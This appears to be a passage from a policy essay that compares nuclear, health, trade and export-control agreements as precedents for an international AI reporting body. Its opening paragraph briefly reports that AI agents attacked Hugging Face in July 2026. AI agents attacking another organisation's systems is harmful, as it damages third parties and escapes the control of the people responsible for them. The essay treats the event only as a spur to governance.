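The negotiators had several advantages. Both superpowers had belonged to the IAEA for almost 30 years, and it already had the staff to organise the talks. At a meeting in August, Soviet officials were also unusually frank about most of the reactor's faults, though they still tended to blame its operators. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no comparable AI agency could call governments together to draft a convention. This is a good argument for creating a universal body before a disaster, even if the body can do little at first.

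The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* was easy to accept partly because it requires little. A state must report the time, place and nature of an accident at a listed type of facility if radiation could cross a border and affect another state's safety. Reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary, although Indonesia had asked for a wider scope during the talks.

A state can still say nothing about an accident. In the autumn of 2017, other countries learned of a release of radioactive ruthenium only because monitoring stations across Europe detected it. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

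World Health Organization (WHO) members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. Governments must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also use unofficial reports, and it can warn other countries if a government won't confirm them.

Governments still have a strong reason to keep quiet about outbreaks, because other countries may close their borders. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions, but 47 states imposed them anyway. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016) argues that leaders used the restrictions to protect themselves from criticism at home. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (2022) reports that border closures were common again during COVID-19,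 although the WHO had advised against restrictions in January 2020. After South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

Fear of such bans seems to delay reports. *Concealing Disease* examined outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that reporting depends on governments' willingness to disclose outbreaks as well as their ability to detect them. But Ge (2022) finds that governments reported more often once the regulations let the WHO publish without their consent, because hiding an outbreak no longer reliably protected them. In a later version of the paper, *Empowered by Information* (2025), Ge argues that the effect is strongest for politically isolated states.

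That result is encouraging for an AI reporting body that includes rivals. It could publish reports from victims and employees without waiting for the developer's government to agree. But the WHO's experience also suggests that if members promised not to impose new chip controls in response to a report, many would break that promise under pressure from voters.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who began | Depth | The rival's part | Outcome |
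|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A UN commission of 12 states | Very deep: international control of nuclear industry and sanctions without a veto | The Soviet Union took part and abstained | Never took effect |
| GATT and WTO, from 1947 | 23 governments | Deep on trade | China left in 1950 and returned in 2001 on stricter terms | Nearly worldwide, but members dispute compliance |
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Seven Western states | Moderate: common lists, but no treaty or penalties | The Soviet Union was the target | Lasted 44 years, then gave way to a looser group with Russia |
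| IAEA statute, 1954–1956 | Eight states friendly to Washington | Shallow at first | The Soviet Union joined during drafting | Still working, with stronger inspections added later |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1975 | Seven suppliers | Moderate: voluntary export rules | The Soviet Union was a founder | Grew to 48 members |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | The IAEA's members | Shallow: basic facts about accidents | The Soviet Union took part from the start | In force within six months, though states can stay silent |
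| FATF, from 1989 | The G7, the European Commission and eight other countries | Moderate: mutual inspection and public lists | Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007 | Grew to 39 members by 2021 |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | Every member of the convention that wished to take part | Deep: declarations, visits and investigations | Russia and China took part | Collapsed after the United States rejected it |
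| Revised health regulations, from 2005 | The WHO's members | Moderate: reports within 24 hours, but no penalties | All the major powers took part | More reporting, but travel bans continue |

At first sight, the agreements in the table that started small did better. GATT, CoCom, the IAEA and the FATF all began without the main rival, and all went into operation. The Baruch Plan and the biological weapons protocol had rivals in the talks from the start, and neither was adopted. The health regulations have worked only partly.

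But governments did not choose these starting groups at random. They tend to form a small group when its members already agree, and that alone would often have been enough for it to succeed. They have to include a rival when a problem can't be solved without it, and those problems are usually harder. The two attempts that failed completely also required the most of governments. One would have taken nuclear industry out of national control, and the other would have sent inspectors into laboratories. How much they required could explain their failure just as well as membership does.

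The choice of cases also affects the result. A coalition that never gets started leaves no institution for historians to study. For instance, six Western European states signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. Among the groups that included rivals, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention was also omitted. It has strict inspections, covers private factories, and includes the United States, Russia and China. If getting started counts as success and the health regulations count as a failure, the small groups succeeded in four of four cases, and the groups that included a rival succeeded in two of five. Adding the two omitted cases changes the scores to four of five and three of six.

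"Success" also has several meanings. CoCom did what its members wanted for decades, but its target never joined. Nearly every state that mattered joined the early notification convention, but it requires only a short report. With nine cases that differ this much, the table can show what is possible but not how likely each order is to work.

### How AI differs

AI is moving faster than most of these negotiations did. The IAEA's statute took almost three years from Eisenhower's speech to signature, and China's entry into the WTO took 15 years. The leading AI models change within months, and the American lead over China is only months long. Admitting states as slowly as the WTO admitted China could therefore take longer than the coalition's lead lasts. Of the nine agreements, only the early notification convention entered into force less than a year after the event that prompted it, and it had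 the support of an existing agency.

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. When American and Soviet officials discussed uranium in 1955, they were mostly discussing material that their own governments controlled. An American negotiator today would be making promises about work at OpenAI or Anthropic that the government may not fully understand. The FATF is a better precedent, because it has spent decades getting governments to supervise private banks. Concern for companies' secrets helped to end the biological weapons talks, and it could also obstruct talks on AI. Companies can also make commitments before governments do, as Anthropic did when it agreed to admit outside evaluators.

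AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of an American bomb, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Fischer observes that once the basic discovery was public, building a nuclear weapon was largely a matter of engineering, so technical barriers could not stop its spread in the long run. He estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries could make a simple one, and most had political reasons not to. If AI spreads more easily, a coalition that relies on keeping it scarce will have less time than the uranium buyers had and will need other countries' cooperation sooner.

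Copying also makes violations harder to find. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident from over 1,000 kilometres away because radiation crossed its border. Copying a model gives off no such signal, and even the victim of a successful intrusion may not notice it for months, as happened with the Australian health portal.
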